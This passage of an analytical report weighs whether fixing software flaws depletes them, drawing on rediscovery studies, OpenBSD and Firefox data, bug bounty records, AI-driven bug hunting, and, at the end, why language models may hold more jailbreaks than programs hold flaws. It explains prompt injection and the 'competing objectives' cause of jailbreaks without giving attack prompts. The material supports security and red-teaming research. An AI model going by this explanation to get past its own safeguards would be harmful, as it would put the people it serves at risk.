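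They also dealt with the problem that patches cut the count short. For each day after the first report, they took only the flaws that were still unpatched and worked out what share of them somebody rediscovered that day. In Chromium, this share fell roughly in proportion to

t^(−0.70),

where t is the number of days since the first report. By day 30, the chance of a second report was about eleven times lower than on day one.

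If every flaw were equally easy to find and people searched at a steady pace, the daily chance of a second report would stay the same. If some flaws were easier to find than others, we would expect the chance to fall, because the easy ones would get their second reports early and leave the hard ones. Atefi and colleagues concluded that there is "a limited pool" of flaws that are quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. A burst of attention would produce a similar pattern, for example if a new release or a well-publicised flaw sent many people to the same code in the same week.

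### A small pool or a few easy flaws?

A high rate of rediscovery can mean that there are few flaws, or that there are many and searchers keep finding the same easy ones. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in a program, and 20 are on both lists. The program might have 500 flaws that are all equally easy to find, with each team finding a fifth of them. Or it might have 45 easy flaws and 100,000 hard ones. Each team could then find 30 easy flaws, 20 of them shared, and 70 hard ones, almost none of them shared.

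To tell the two programs apart, the developer can fix all 180 known flaws and ask the teams to search again for just as long. In the program that had 500 flaws, 320 remain. Each team finds a fifth of these, or 64, and about 13 match, so the overlap is still 20%. In the other program, only about five easy flaws remain. Each team finds about 73 flaws, nearly all of them hard, and only two or so match, so the overlap is 3%. Each team's count is down from 100 in both programs, so after one round the overlap distinguishes them much better than the count does. After a second round of fixes, the count would also distinguish them, because each team would find about 41 flaws in the program that began with 500 and still about 70 in the other.

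Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a real program, but existing records allow a rougher check. If all flaws were equally easy to find and stayed open equally long, duplicates would fall on them at random. At Chrome's duplicate rate of 10.8%, only about 6% of the flaws with any duplicate would have two or more. According to Herr and colleagues, the actual share was about 20%. For Firefox and Android it was around 30%, compared with about 7% and 12% respectively expected by chance. One flaw in their data had 11 duplicates.

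Some of this excess must come from flaws that stayed unpatched longer and had more time to collect reports. Herr and colleagues also warn that hunters sometimes use several names to report one flaw, which would inflate the number of flaws with many duplicates. But together with the falling daily chance, the excess suggests that a fairly small group of easy flaws accounts for much of the rediscovery. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how many hard flaws these programs contain.

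Low rediscovery rates are ambiguous as well. Ablon and Bogart note that the small overlap they found could mean that software has many flaws, that flaws are very hard to find, or both. If there are few flaws and each takes years to find, a fix will seldom remove one that an attacker already knows about, but it will noticeably reduce the number left for the next attacker to find.

Whether a particular fix will hinder attackers depends less on the total number of flaws than on whether attackers look in the same places as the people who report them. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. All of the Chromium ones affected stable releases, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported. In Firefox, attackers most often used flaws in the XPConnect component, which outsiders rarely reported on. The samples are small and include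 only attacks that somebody noticed, but they suggest that two bug hunters may be more likely to find the same flaw than a bug hunter and an attacker are.

### Searchers with the same AI tools

In 2026, maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began to complain about duplicate reports of security flaws. In a comment reposted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, wrote that these had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said that cases of two people reporting the same bug now came up daily, which had "never happened before". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, described different groups reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026). Another contributor to that discussion advised treating any flaw found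 with a language model as already public.

These accounts don't include a rate of rediscovery, and the growth in reports could explain many of the duplicates by itself. Reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, an increase of about 20 times. If the pool of flaws and the time to fix each one stay the same, each reported flaw becomes about 20 times as likely to get a second report before the fix. There are also about 20 times as many reports, so duplicates grow about 400 times. One duplicate a year would become about eight a week, even if the new searchers were no more alike than the old ones.

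According to new Linux kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Independent finds would usually be spread over the days or weeks before a fix, so finds on the same day suggest a common cause, such as many people running the same model on newly published code. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, blames people "finding the same things with the same tools". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that the kernel's maintainers now require people to report such bugs publicly.

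If attackers use AI tools too, fixing a flaw that these tools find easily is worth more than the older rediscovery rates imply, but the developer has only days to do it.

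## Does a program run out of flaws as they are fixed?

If fixing flaws uses them up, people should find new ones more and more slowly. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla looked for such a slowdown but found no convincing evidence of one. Later studies found a gradual slowdown in the old code of a carefully maintained operating system, but flaws in newer code offset much of it. In 2026, AI models found hundreds of flaws in a browser that experts had been searching for years.

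### Rescorla's search for a slowdown

Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of the ICAT database. He first examined single versions of four operating systems, because new releases can add flaws. Windows NT 4.0 had 111 recorded flaws, Solaris 2.5.1 had 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 had 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 had 39. For each system, he counted the flaws found in each quarter after release and fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the counts. He also applied the Laplace test, which checks whether events cluster towards the beginning or end of a period. None of the four systems showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. The Laplace test was significant only at the very end of each record, where Rescorla thought the data were too incomplete to trust.

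He then looked at 1,391 flaws from a wider range of programs and dated each one from the release of the earliest version known to contain it. When he grouped them by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The pooled flaws declined with a half-life of about 2.5 years, but this exaggerates depletion because fewer programs had reached the later ages. The decline was slightly slower when he kept only the severe flaws.

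Rescorla concluded that the data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is much weaker than showing that the rate was constant. For Solaris, his best-fitting line falls by roughly 40% over about seven years, from around five flaws a quarter to around three. The 95% margin of error runs from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of about a fifth. A study this imprecise could easily miss a large decline. Better tools or more searchers could also have hidden a decline, because Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of flaws found.

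### The case against reporting flaws

Rescorla combined this result with his argument that patches help attackers. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw that nobody else knows about. Reporting it leads to a patch, and then to attacks on users who have not installed the patch, at a cost C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker finds it too. The attacker then exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost C_priv, until somebody notices and the public phase follows anyway. If p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting reduces the expected damage only when

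p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

At p = 10%, close to the rediscovery rate for Chrome, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones. Rescorla reasoned that if discovery never slows down, the pool must be practically infinite and p close to zero, so reporting always does harm.

Rescorla also worked through a case that favours reporting, in which attackers eventually find every flaw at the pace of the pooled curve. Reporting a flaw then only brings forward a cost that would have come later. If people discount future costs by 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only when a period of secret attacks would make a flaw at least 12% more costly overall. At a discount rate of 12%, the threshold is 52%. He doubted that secret attacks add that much, partly because of a claim that flaws leak about a month after attackers discover them. But the exploits in the RAND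 study stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, so a month seems far too short for careful attackers.

Rescorla limited the argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and thought that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. He also noted that the trade-off is different for a vendor that can fix flaws without revealing them. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers is close to that position, because it can change the model for every user at once. For jailbreaks, his doubts that fixing flaws leaves fewer to find therefore matter more than his case against reporting them.

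### Depletion in OpenBSD

Ozment replied in 2005 with cleaner data on OpenBSD, whose developers put security first. Two of the reliability growth models he tried fitted the data, and both indicated that the pool of flaws was shrinking. Ozment and Schechter used a larger data set the next year in *Milk or Wine* and found that the decline began later and was slower than the 2005 paper had suggested. Ozment added a note to the 2005 paper telling readers to use the newer results.

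OpenBSD was a good place to look for depletion. Its developers had already audited the code for security, so if OpenBSD had shown no decline, less careful projects presumably would not show one either. Every change to its code was also on public record, so Ozment and Schechter could trace each flaw to the release that introduced it instead of relying on a database that often listed only recent versions.

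The study covered 140 flaws that people reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 of which were already in the code at the start of that period. People reported 58 of these older flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% ranges around those counts, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenBSD's decline did not become statistically significant on the Laplace test until the end of the sixth year. FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0 had been out for only about three years when Rescorla's data ended, so he would probably have missed a similar decline in either of them. The speeds found in the two studies are also closer than their conclusions suggest. The median lifetime of the older OpenBSD flaws was at least 2.6 years, and the half-life of Rescorla's pooled curve was about 2.5 years.

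Ozment and Schechter also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the older flaws by the end of the study. This figure deserves little weight. It comes from Musa's logarithmic model, the only one of seven that fitted the data acceptably, and in its usual form that model has no fixed total number of flaws. As under Anderson's K/t rule, discoveries slow down but never stop. The model's estimated rate for OpenBSD falls from 0.051 to 0.024 flaws a day over the study. If the curve continued for another seven and a half years, people would find about 50 more of the older flaws, but the 67.6% figure implies that only about 42 were left.

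A more serious problem is that nobody recorded how much effort went into searching OpenBSD for flaws, so a loss of interest in the old code could also explain the decline. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) has a similar problem with its 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. The number of people contributing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a rise in fixes could mean either that there were more flaws to fix or that more people were working on them.

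### New code

Fixing can use up the flaws in old code without making the whole program much safer. The counts that Ozment and Schechter give for each OpenBSD release, converted here to yearly rates, show how this happened:

| Flaws repaired per year | First four years | Last three and a half years |
|---|---|---|
| In code from before the study | 14.5 | 8.3 |
| In code added or changed since | 5.5 | 8.9 |
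| Total | 20.0 | 17.1 |

Repairs to the old code fell by 43%, but repairs to the whole system fell by 14%. The rise in the middle row shows that people had not lost interest in OpenBSD as a whole, although they may have shifted their attention from the old code to the new.

The amount of new code was a poor predictor of the number of new flaws. Versions 2.4 and 2.8 each added about 400,000 lines, but people eventually reported 14 flaws in the code added in 2.4 (33 per million lines) and none in the code added in 2.8. Ozment and Schechter suspected that version 2.4 stood out because it added security software such as OpenSSL, which tends to contain flaws and to attract people looking for them.

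Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data, covering 1,630 flaws. Known flaws per million lines of code fell over time in both programs, but in newly added code the rate fluctuated without steadily improving. The researchers concluded that both programs had become more secure even though their developers were not reliably writing safer code.

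Google had more success with new code in Android, its operating system for phones. It moved new code to languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors, and left much of the old code as it was. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites Google's figures showing that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors very probably fell a great deal too, because if it had stayed the same, other kinds of vulnerability would have had to grow about thirteenfold to produce that drop in share.

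Old code becomes safer when people keep finding its flaws and nobody adds new ones, but not through age alone. If flaws have a half-life of 2.5 years and no new ones are added, their number falls by about 80% in six years. Regularly removing flaws can therefore make little difference while a program keeps changing, but the same rate of removal can make a large difference once the developer stops adding flaws of the same kind.

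### Fixes that fail

Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Li and Paxson of 4,080 security fixes, in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. These incomplete fixes have little effect on how many flaws remain, since 100 fixes still remove about 93. But an incomplete fix can help attackers a lot, because once published it shows them where to look. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown vulnerabilities, found that many of the flaws attackers exploited were variants of ones vendors had already patched.

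A vendor can sometimes block every variant of an attack at once, including those nobody has found yet. Several researchers had found ways out of Firefox's sandbox, which isolates the code that displays web pages from the rest of the browser. They did it by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers made these templates unchangeable by default instead of patching the escapes one by one. When Mozilla later set AI models to attack the browser, the logs showed many attempts at the same kind of escape, which the new design blocked.

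### AI models search Firefox

Before 2026, Firefox seemed to have been thoroughly searched for flaws. Mozilla had its own team of attackers, ran fuzzers constantly and paid outsiders for reports. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025.

Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic contacted Mozilla about a security bug, and Mozilla asked Anthropic to look for more with its model Claude. The search produced more than 100 bug reports, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). They included 22 security flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, released in February. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with that model. Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and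 11 as low.

In April as a whole, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in 17 months at the 2025 rate. Many were old. Of those Mozilla described, one had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. A third, in the handling of HTML tables, had escaped fuzzers for years even though a very small test page could trigger it. So while Firefox's known flaws were declining, there were still many that nobody had found. Shi and colleagues had warned that recent releases might contain more flaws than their figures showed, and the same was evidently true of much older code.

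The second search found 12 times as many flaws as the first, so the first had not found them all. It is harder to tell how much of the increase came from the stronger model, because Mozilla also improved its tools between the two searches. It built a system that ran many copies of a model at once, each looking for bugs in one file. The model had to produce a test that triggered each bug it reported, which weeded out false alarms. The second search probably also covered more of the code.

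Showing that flaws are running out would require searching the same code again with the same model and the same amount of effort. Neither of Mozilla's posts describes such a search. Besides the 271 flaws in Firefox 150, Mythos Preview found roughly 37 that Mozilla fixed in other April releases, including Firefox 149.0.2. Other AI models found about 37 more, as did older methods such as fuzzing. Those older methods alone led to more fixes in April than Mozilla had made in a typical month of 2025. One month is too short to show a trend, but the older methods had evidently not run out of flaws to find. In early May, Mozilla said that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs and that its searches still concentrated on selected parts of the code.

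Mozilla nevertheless argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Its engineers knew of no kind of flaw that human experts could find but Mythos Preview could not. The model also hadn't found anything that an elite researcher could not have found. They argue this is because people design a browser in separate parts so that others can understand it, which limits how obscure its bugs can be. Once machines can cheaply find everything that experts can, an attacker gains much less by spending months looking for a single flaw.

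The argument is weaker because nobody knows how many flaws there are. A finite number can still be far too many to fix, and the comparison with human experts covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody has already found. Mozilla also says its forecast could fail if AI writes more of the code and people stop understanding it, because bugs could then become more complex as fast as the search for them improves.

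### Disclosures across all software

Recorded vulnerabilities have also surged in software in general. Lbath and colleagues counted entries in the CVE list, the main public register of vulnerabilities. They found 89,749 for January to October 2026, up from 39,638 for the same months of 2025. The monthly count almost quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

The surge included old flaws. Reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase followed the general rise in reports, but the share of old flaws also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. These figures cover only flaws whose age Lbath and colleagues could establish, which were most of those in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of the rest.

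The number of people searching had also grown. Among records that name a finder, the number of different finders was 2.6 times as high as a year earlier, while the number of records was 2.1 times as high, so records per finder fell by about a fifth. This drop might be an early sign of depletion if the group of searchers had stayed the same, but 70% of the credits went to people with no earlier credit, and beginners may find fewer flaws each. How much of the surge is due to AI is also unclear, because fewer than 3% of the records name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool.

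Some people in the industry expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code, while others think that fixing bugs one at a time will never end it. Lbath and colleagues point out that the first forecast depends on bugs being sparse. They saw "no sign of exhaustion so far" in the code they could date, and they treat depletion as an open question. Total bug counts can't show whether the supply is shrinking while the number of searchers is growing this fast.

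### A pool for each kind of searcher

The Firefox searches are easier to understand if each kind of searcher has its own pool of flaws that it could find with reasonable effort. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a fuzzer can find and 1,000 that it can't, because finding them requires reasoning about the code. A team with fuzzers finds and fixes 95 of the 100. If those 100 were equally easy to find, the team's next find will take 20 times as long as its first, and it might reasonably think the program is almost clean. But for an AI model that finds all 1,100 equally easily, the 95 fixes increase the time to the next find by only 9%. Similarly, a red team that can no longer jailbreak a model may have run out of only the jailbreaks it is able to find, while many remain for other kinds of searchers.

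Defenders with better search tools than attackers can remove most of the flaws that attackers are able to find, even while their own tools keep finding more. Mozilla had this advantage in April, when Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but such a lead may not last long. According to Lbath and colleagues, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months after those partners got access. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. The comparison measured how well the models exploit flaws, not how well they find them, but attackers need both skills.

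A few months may be enough for Mozilla, which had more than 100 people contributing code to its effort. Many smaller projects cannot work that fast, and the number of remaining flaws falls only when somebody fixes them. By November 2026, the maintainers of other software had fixed 165 (about 5%) of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly.

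## What do bug bounty records show about diminishing returns?

Rescorla and Ozment studied the dates when flaws were discovered. Bug bounty records usually also show who found each flaw and what the company paid for it. A typical entry includes the report date and the flaw's severity, and may note that somebody had already reported it. If fixing flaws uses them up, bounty hunters should find fewer as a programme ages, or the company should have to pay more for each one.

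However, the records leave out most of the effort. They don't include a month's search that finds nothing, or a flaw sold to an exploit broker, who may resell it to attackers. They also leave out some duplicate discoveries. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offer a reward only for the first usable report of a flaw, so a hunter who suspects that somebody else has already reported it has little reason to report it too.

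### What two browsers paid

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, or about $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws, or about $3,000 each. Bounty hunters found 28% of the vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories over that period and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost roughly as much as employing one more security engineer, according to Network Computing.

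Firefox had far more critical flaws than Chrome, so the higher price for Firefox flaws did not mean that they were scarcer. Finifter and colleagues attributed the gap in critical flaws to how the two browsers were built. The companies also paid differently. Mozilla offered a fixed sum, while Google usually paid little but offered a chance of a large reward.

The average price of a Firefox bug did not rise later either. From 2017 to 2019, Mozilla paid $965,750 for 348 bugs, an average of $2,775. That is about 116 bugs a year, compared with about 63 a year in the earlier study, at a slightly lower average price. If hunters had been running out of flaws, we would expect Mozilla to have received fewer bugs for its money. But Firefox had gained a lot of new code by then, and probably more hunters.

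### Hunters run out before the flaws do

Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015) studied HackerOne in the United States and Wooyun in China, two bounty platforms that ran programmes for many companies at once. Both had large and growing communities of hunters, yet a considerable number of the organisations on HackerOne were receiving fewer reports over time. Organisations that paid more tended to receive more reports.

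Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, looked more closely at 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most had a burst of finds within weeks of launch. After that, the typical rate of finds fell roughly in proportion to

t^(−0.4),

where t is the time since launch. At ten times the age, a programme receives about 40% as many finds per week. This is a much gentler decline than under Anderson's K/t rule, which would leave 10%. If the curve continued, doubling a programme's age would raise its total finds by about half, and the total would never level off. Some programmes didn't follow the curve at all. Twitter's finds came in at an almost constant rate, and those of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

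Part of the decline came from bug hunters moving to other programmes. In the simplest version of their analysis, Maillart and colleagues found that each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. A company can therefore receive fewer reports because another company has launched a programme, even if its own software has not changed.

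The decline was much steeper for individual hunters. Within one programme, the frequency of a hunter's k-th find fell as k^(−1.85), so a tenth find was about 70 times rarer than a first. Total earnings grew as k^1.40, so ten finds paid about 25 times as much as one. Multiplying the two gives the expected payoff, which fell as k^(−0.45), to about a third of its starting value by the tenth find. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly with each find. Hunters therefore did better by moving to a new programme than by continuing to search an old one.

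Maillart and colleagues explain this with a theory that Anderson had helped develop. Each tester has skills and habits that expose some flaws and miss others. Once a tester has found the flaws that suit those skills, finding more becomes much harder, but a newcomer with different skills can more easily find flaws the first tester missed.

If a program has 1,000 flaws and each hunter can find only ten of them, a separate random ten for each hunter, the first will find ten and then nothing more, however long the search lasts. At that point 99% of the flaws remain, although the program looks exhausted from that hunter's record. The eleventh hunter will still find about nine new flaws, and the hundred-and-first nearly four. In this example, the number of new flaws each newcomer finds falls in proportion to the number remaining. Comparing newcomers who have searched for equal times would therefore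 be a much better test of depletion than following one hunter, or one red team, over the years.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because Maillart and colleagues could not see how long anyone searched. A hunter who stopped after two finds may have run out of ideas, but may also have become bored or found a job. Finifter and colleagues also found that most people who earned a reward from either browser earned only one, which is consistent with any of these reasons.

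Maillart also found that programmes with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. If the hunters had been competing for a small pool of flaws, doubling their number should have less than doubled the finds. The result is only limited evidence against such competition, because it compares different companies, and a company with more flaws probably attracts more hunters. The data also come from lists of rewards, so they appear to leave out hunters who found nothing, which would mean that every hunter counted adds at least one find.

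### Price as a measure of scarcity

Prices offer a way round the missing hours, because hunters will not search for long unless the reward covers their time. In the simple model, the average wait for a find among N flaws is 1/(rN) hours, where r is the hourly rate of finding each one. If an hour of the hunter's time is worth w dollars, the reward has to be at least

w/(rN).

In the earlier example of a system with 50 flaws, the wait was 200 hours, so at $50 an hour the reward would have to be $10,000. After 25 fixes, it would have to be $20,000. In the system with a million flaws, the same 25 fixes would raise the reward by 25 cents. A company that kept adjusting its reward to get a steady flow of reports could therefore tell from its own accounts whether its pool of flaws was shrinking. Guido's proposal to use a bounty as a gauge relies on the same reasoning.

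Companies choose their own bounty rewards and may leave them unchanged for years. Google hardly changed the rewards in its main bounty programme between 2013 and July 2024, when it raised the maximum for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal data to examine what happened after the increase.

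In the 18 months before the change, hunters reported about one of these top-tier flaws every three months. In the six months after it, they reported more than three a month. The average payment for such a flaw only a little more than doubled, from about $7,400 to $16,600, but the rate of finds rose tenfold. The earlier rate was evidently low because hunters were spending their time on other things, not because Google's most important systems had almost no flaws left for outsiders to find.

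The tenfold rise is based on counts of about 6 and about 20 flaws, so its exact size is uncertain. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have drawn some extra attention. Wang and colleagues had no data on how many flaws existed at any time, so some of the finds could have come from new code. But finds did not rise significantly in two other Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same.

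Money had much less effect on the number of flaws reported overall, with a doubling of the average payment expected to bring in only about 20% more. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters may already be finding nearly as many of the easy flaws as they can. If so, the programme was running short of easy flaws but still had valuable ones to find. New hunters supplied much of the increase, as we would expect from Maillart's explanation. About as many joined each month as before, but they included a small group who were unusually productive.

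### Why a higher price may not mean fewer flaws

OpenAI's bounty for ordinary software flaws, which is separate from its efforts to find jailbreaks, pays much more than it did when it opened in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI paid an average of $1,287.50 for the first 14 flaws, with most rewards between $200 and $300. OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, when it raised its maximum to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. The top payout reached $172,000 in November 2026.

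That last increase was proportionally larger for less severe flaws. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the base reward for an exceptional flaw can still reach $100,000, and bonuses make up the rest of the $172,000. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Under the simple formula, if the reward needed rose fourfold, three-quarters of the pool would be gone.

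OpenAI had other reasons to pay more. An attacker who broke into ChatGPT could probably do more damage in 2026 than in 2023, so each fix was worth more to the company regardless of how many flaws remained. OpenAI also competes with other companies and exploit brokers for hunters' time. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer far more than bounty programmes, though for a narrower range of flaws.

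AI tools that speed up the search for flaws can raise or lower bug bounty rewards. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes how the company uses its own models to find and fix flaws. If the models remove the easy flaws first, outsiders will need larger rewards to look for the hard ones. That would be real depletion, but only of the flaws that the models can find. Bounty hunters also have AI tools, which reduce the time they need to find each flaw. If a tool cut the time needed to find any flaw by a factor of 100 while fixes removed half the pool, the reward needed would fall by a factor of 50. A company that looked only at rewards would wrongly conclude that flaws had become far more plentiful.

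Google cut some bug bounty rewards and raised others in 2026. SecurityWeek reported that it cut the base reward for a memory error in Chrome to $500, with more for flaws that attackers could easily reach and exploit. It offered up to $1.5 million for a certain kind of attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones. According to TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million*, the aim was to pay most for flaws that AI can't easily find. The two rewards mostly reflect how hard the flaws are to find and how much damage they could do, so they don't show how many flaws are left.

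### A flood of AI-written reports

Google changed its Chrome rewards because it was getting so many bug reports. By March 2026, it had received more than in all of 2025. Google did not say how many described real flaws.

Reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, had reached eight times the normal rate by July 2025, according to Bugcrowd. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, had tried banning people who submitted AI-generated reports, without success. At the end of January 2026, curl closed its bounty, which according to The Stack had turned up about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive for badly researched reports and, ITPro reported, hoped people would still report real flaws without payment. The project moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, but daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again*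 (2026) called the move a mistake, and within a month curl was taking reports through HackerOne again, without the bounty.

Larger organisations had similar trouble. In July 2026 GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one after a surge of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software. It had warned in March about reports of trivial or imaginary bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*), and invalid reports had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google's open-source bounty was one of the two programmes that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison, so researchers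 can no longer use it to see what happens when rewards stay the same.

The flood of invalid reports makes bounty records harder to use as evidence that flaws are running out. If a programme normally gets 100 reports a year and 10 describe real flaws, an eightfold rise made up entirely of invalid reports would cut the share of real ones from 10% to just over 1%. A researcher who used the number of reports to measure effort would conclude that flaws had become eight times harder to find. Overworked reviewers may also take longer to confirm real flaws, which would lower the count for the most recent months. When a programme closes, its count of new finds drops to zero even though the undiscovered flaws remain.

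Duplicate reports are a different problem, because they can be valid. The Linux maintainers' complaints suggest that AI tools have made them more common. A programme that pays only the first finder may then drive away hunters whose reports keep coming second, even if harder flaws remain.

### Reading a bounty on a model's safeguards

Bounties for bypassing a model's safeguards are newer and often pay less. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The journalist Tom Quinn reported a maximum reward of $7,500, while OpenAI was offering up to $100,000 for security flaws. The programme focuses on agents, such as OpenAI's web browser and coding tool, so we may learn little from its records about jailbreaks of ordinary chatbots.

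If a bounty on safeguards attracts few reports, the model may have few jailbreaks, but the reward may also be too low. A hunter whose time is worth $100 an hour loses money on a $7,500 reward if finding a jailbreak takes more than 75 hours. If it takes 200 hours, the hunter needs $20,000 to break even, so a $7,500 reward would attract few reports however many jailbreaks the model had.

There may also be too few people searching, because companies sometimes restrict bounties on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, to applicants they approve. This limits the spread of dangerous information, but it also reduces the variety of skills among the searchers, which Maillart's results suggest matters a great deal.

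An unclaimed reward still gives a rough lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak, if the developer knows that capable people tried for it. The developer could raise the reward, as Google did, and invite hunters who have never attacked the model. To learn whether fixes leave fewer jailbreaks to find, it would have to block the reported ones, keep the model otherwise unchanged, and see whether new hunters needed more time or money to find others.

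## Why might a model have more jailbreaks than a program has flaws?

Flaws in bounty records can only be counted if people agree on what one flaw is. Under MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older version of the rules behind the CVE list, the person handling a report checks whether each problem in it is "independently fixable". Two crashes that the same correction would stop count as one flaw. The rule suits programs because many different inputs go through the same code. A thousand-byte image file can take more than 10^2,400 forms, but an image library processes all of them along a limited number of paths through its code. Böhme's week-long search of libjpeg-turbo found 5,392 paths. A mistake on one path is at a specific place in the code, and correcting it fixes the problem for every file that triggers it.

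A language model has no comparable list of paths. It calculates each answer from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and a developer who sees a jailbreak work usually can't tell which few of those numbers are wrong. In an early comparison of the two fields, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly wrote that a machine-learning system's vulnerabilities are harder to identify precisely because the system is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic.

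A software flaw also breaks a stated rule. Under the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, for instance, a flaw qualifies only if it makes a system violate a security property the system was designed to enforce, such as a limit on who can read a file. For a model, the rule is often a judgement about the answer. The model should help a student understand how infections spread but not help anyone start an epidemic, and reviewers may disagree about the requests in between.

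Many jailbreaks therefore fall outside the usual definition of a software vulnerability. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent may have compromised none of these. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that a CVE for an individual model is usually a mistake, because the real vulnerabilities lie in the software around it. The CVE Board's working group on AI holds a similar view, according to the board's minutes.

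A model also has the harmful ability before anyone attacks it. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) describes jailbreaks as failures of the measures that developers add to contain what a model can already do. To remove a jailbreak completely, the developer must either remove the ability or prevent the model from using it, whatever form the request takes.

Some software flaws can be fixed as a class. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Programmers can prevent this by sending the commands and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives everything as one stream of text,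 with no boundary between instructions and other content. David C was writing about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, but the missing boundary matters for jailbreaks too, because a harmful request and the framing that makes it look acceptable reach the model together.

CSET warned that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Both may be right, since stopping a known attack is much easier than removing the weakness it exploited.

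### Two proposed causes

The best-known explanation of that weakness comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. To refuse, the model may then have to ignore a harmless-looking instruction, something its training also discouraged.

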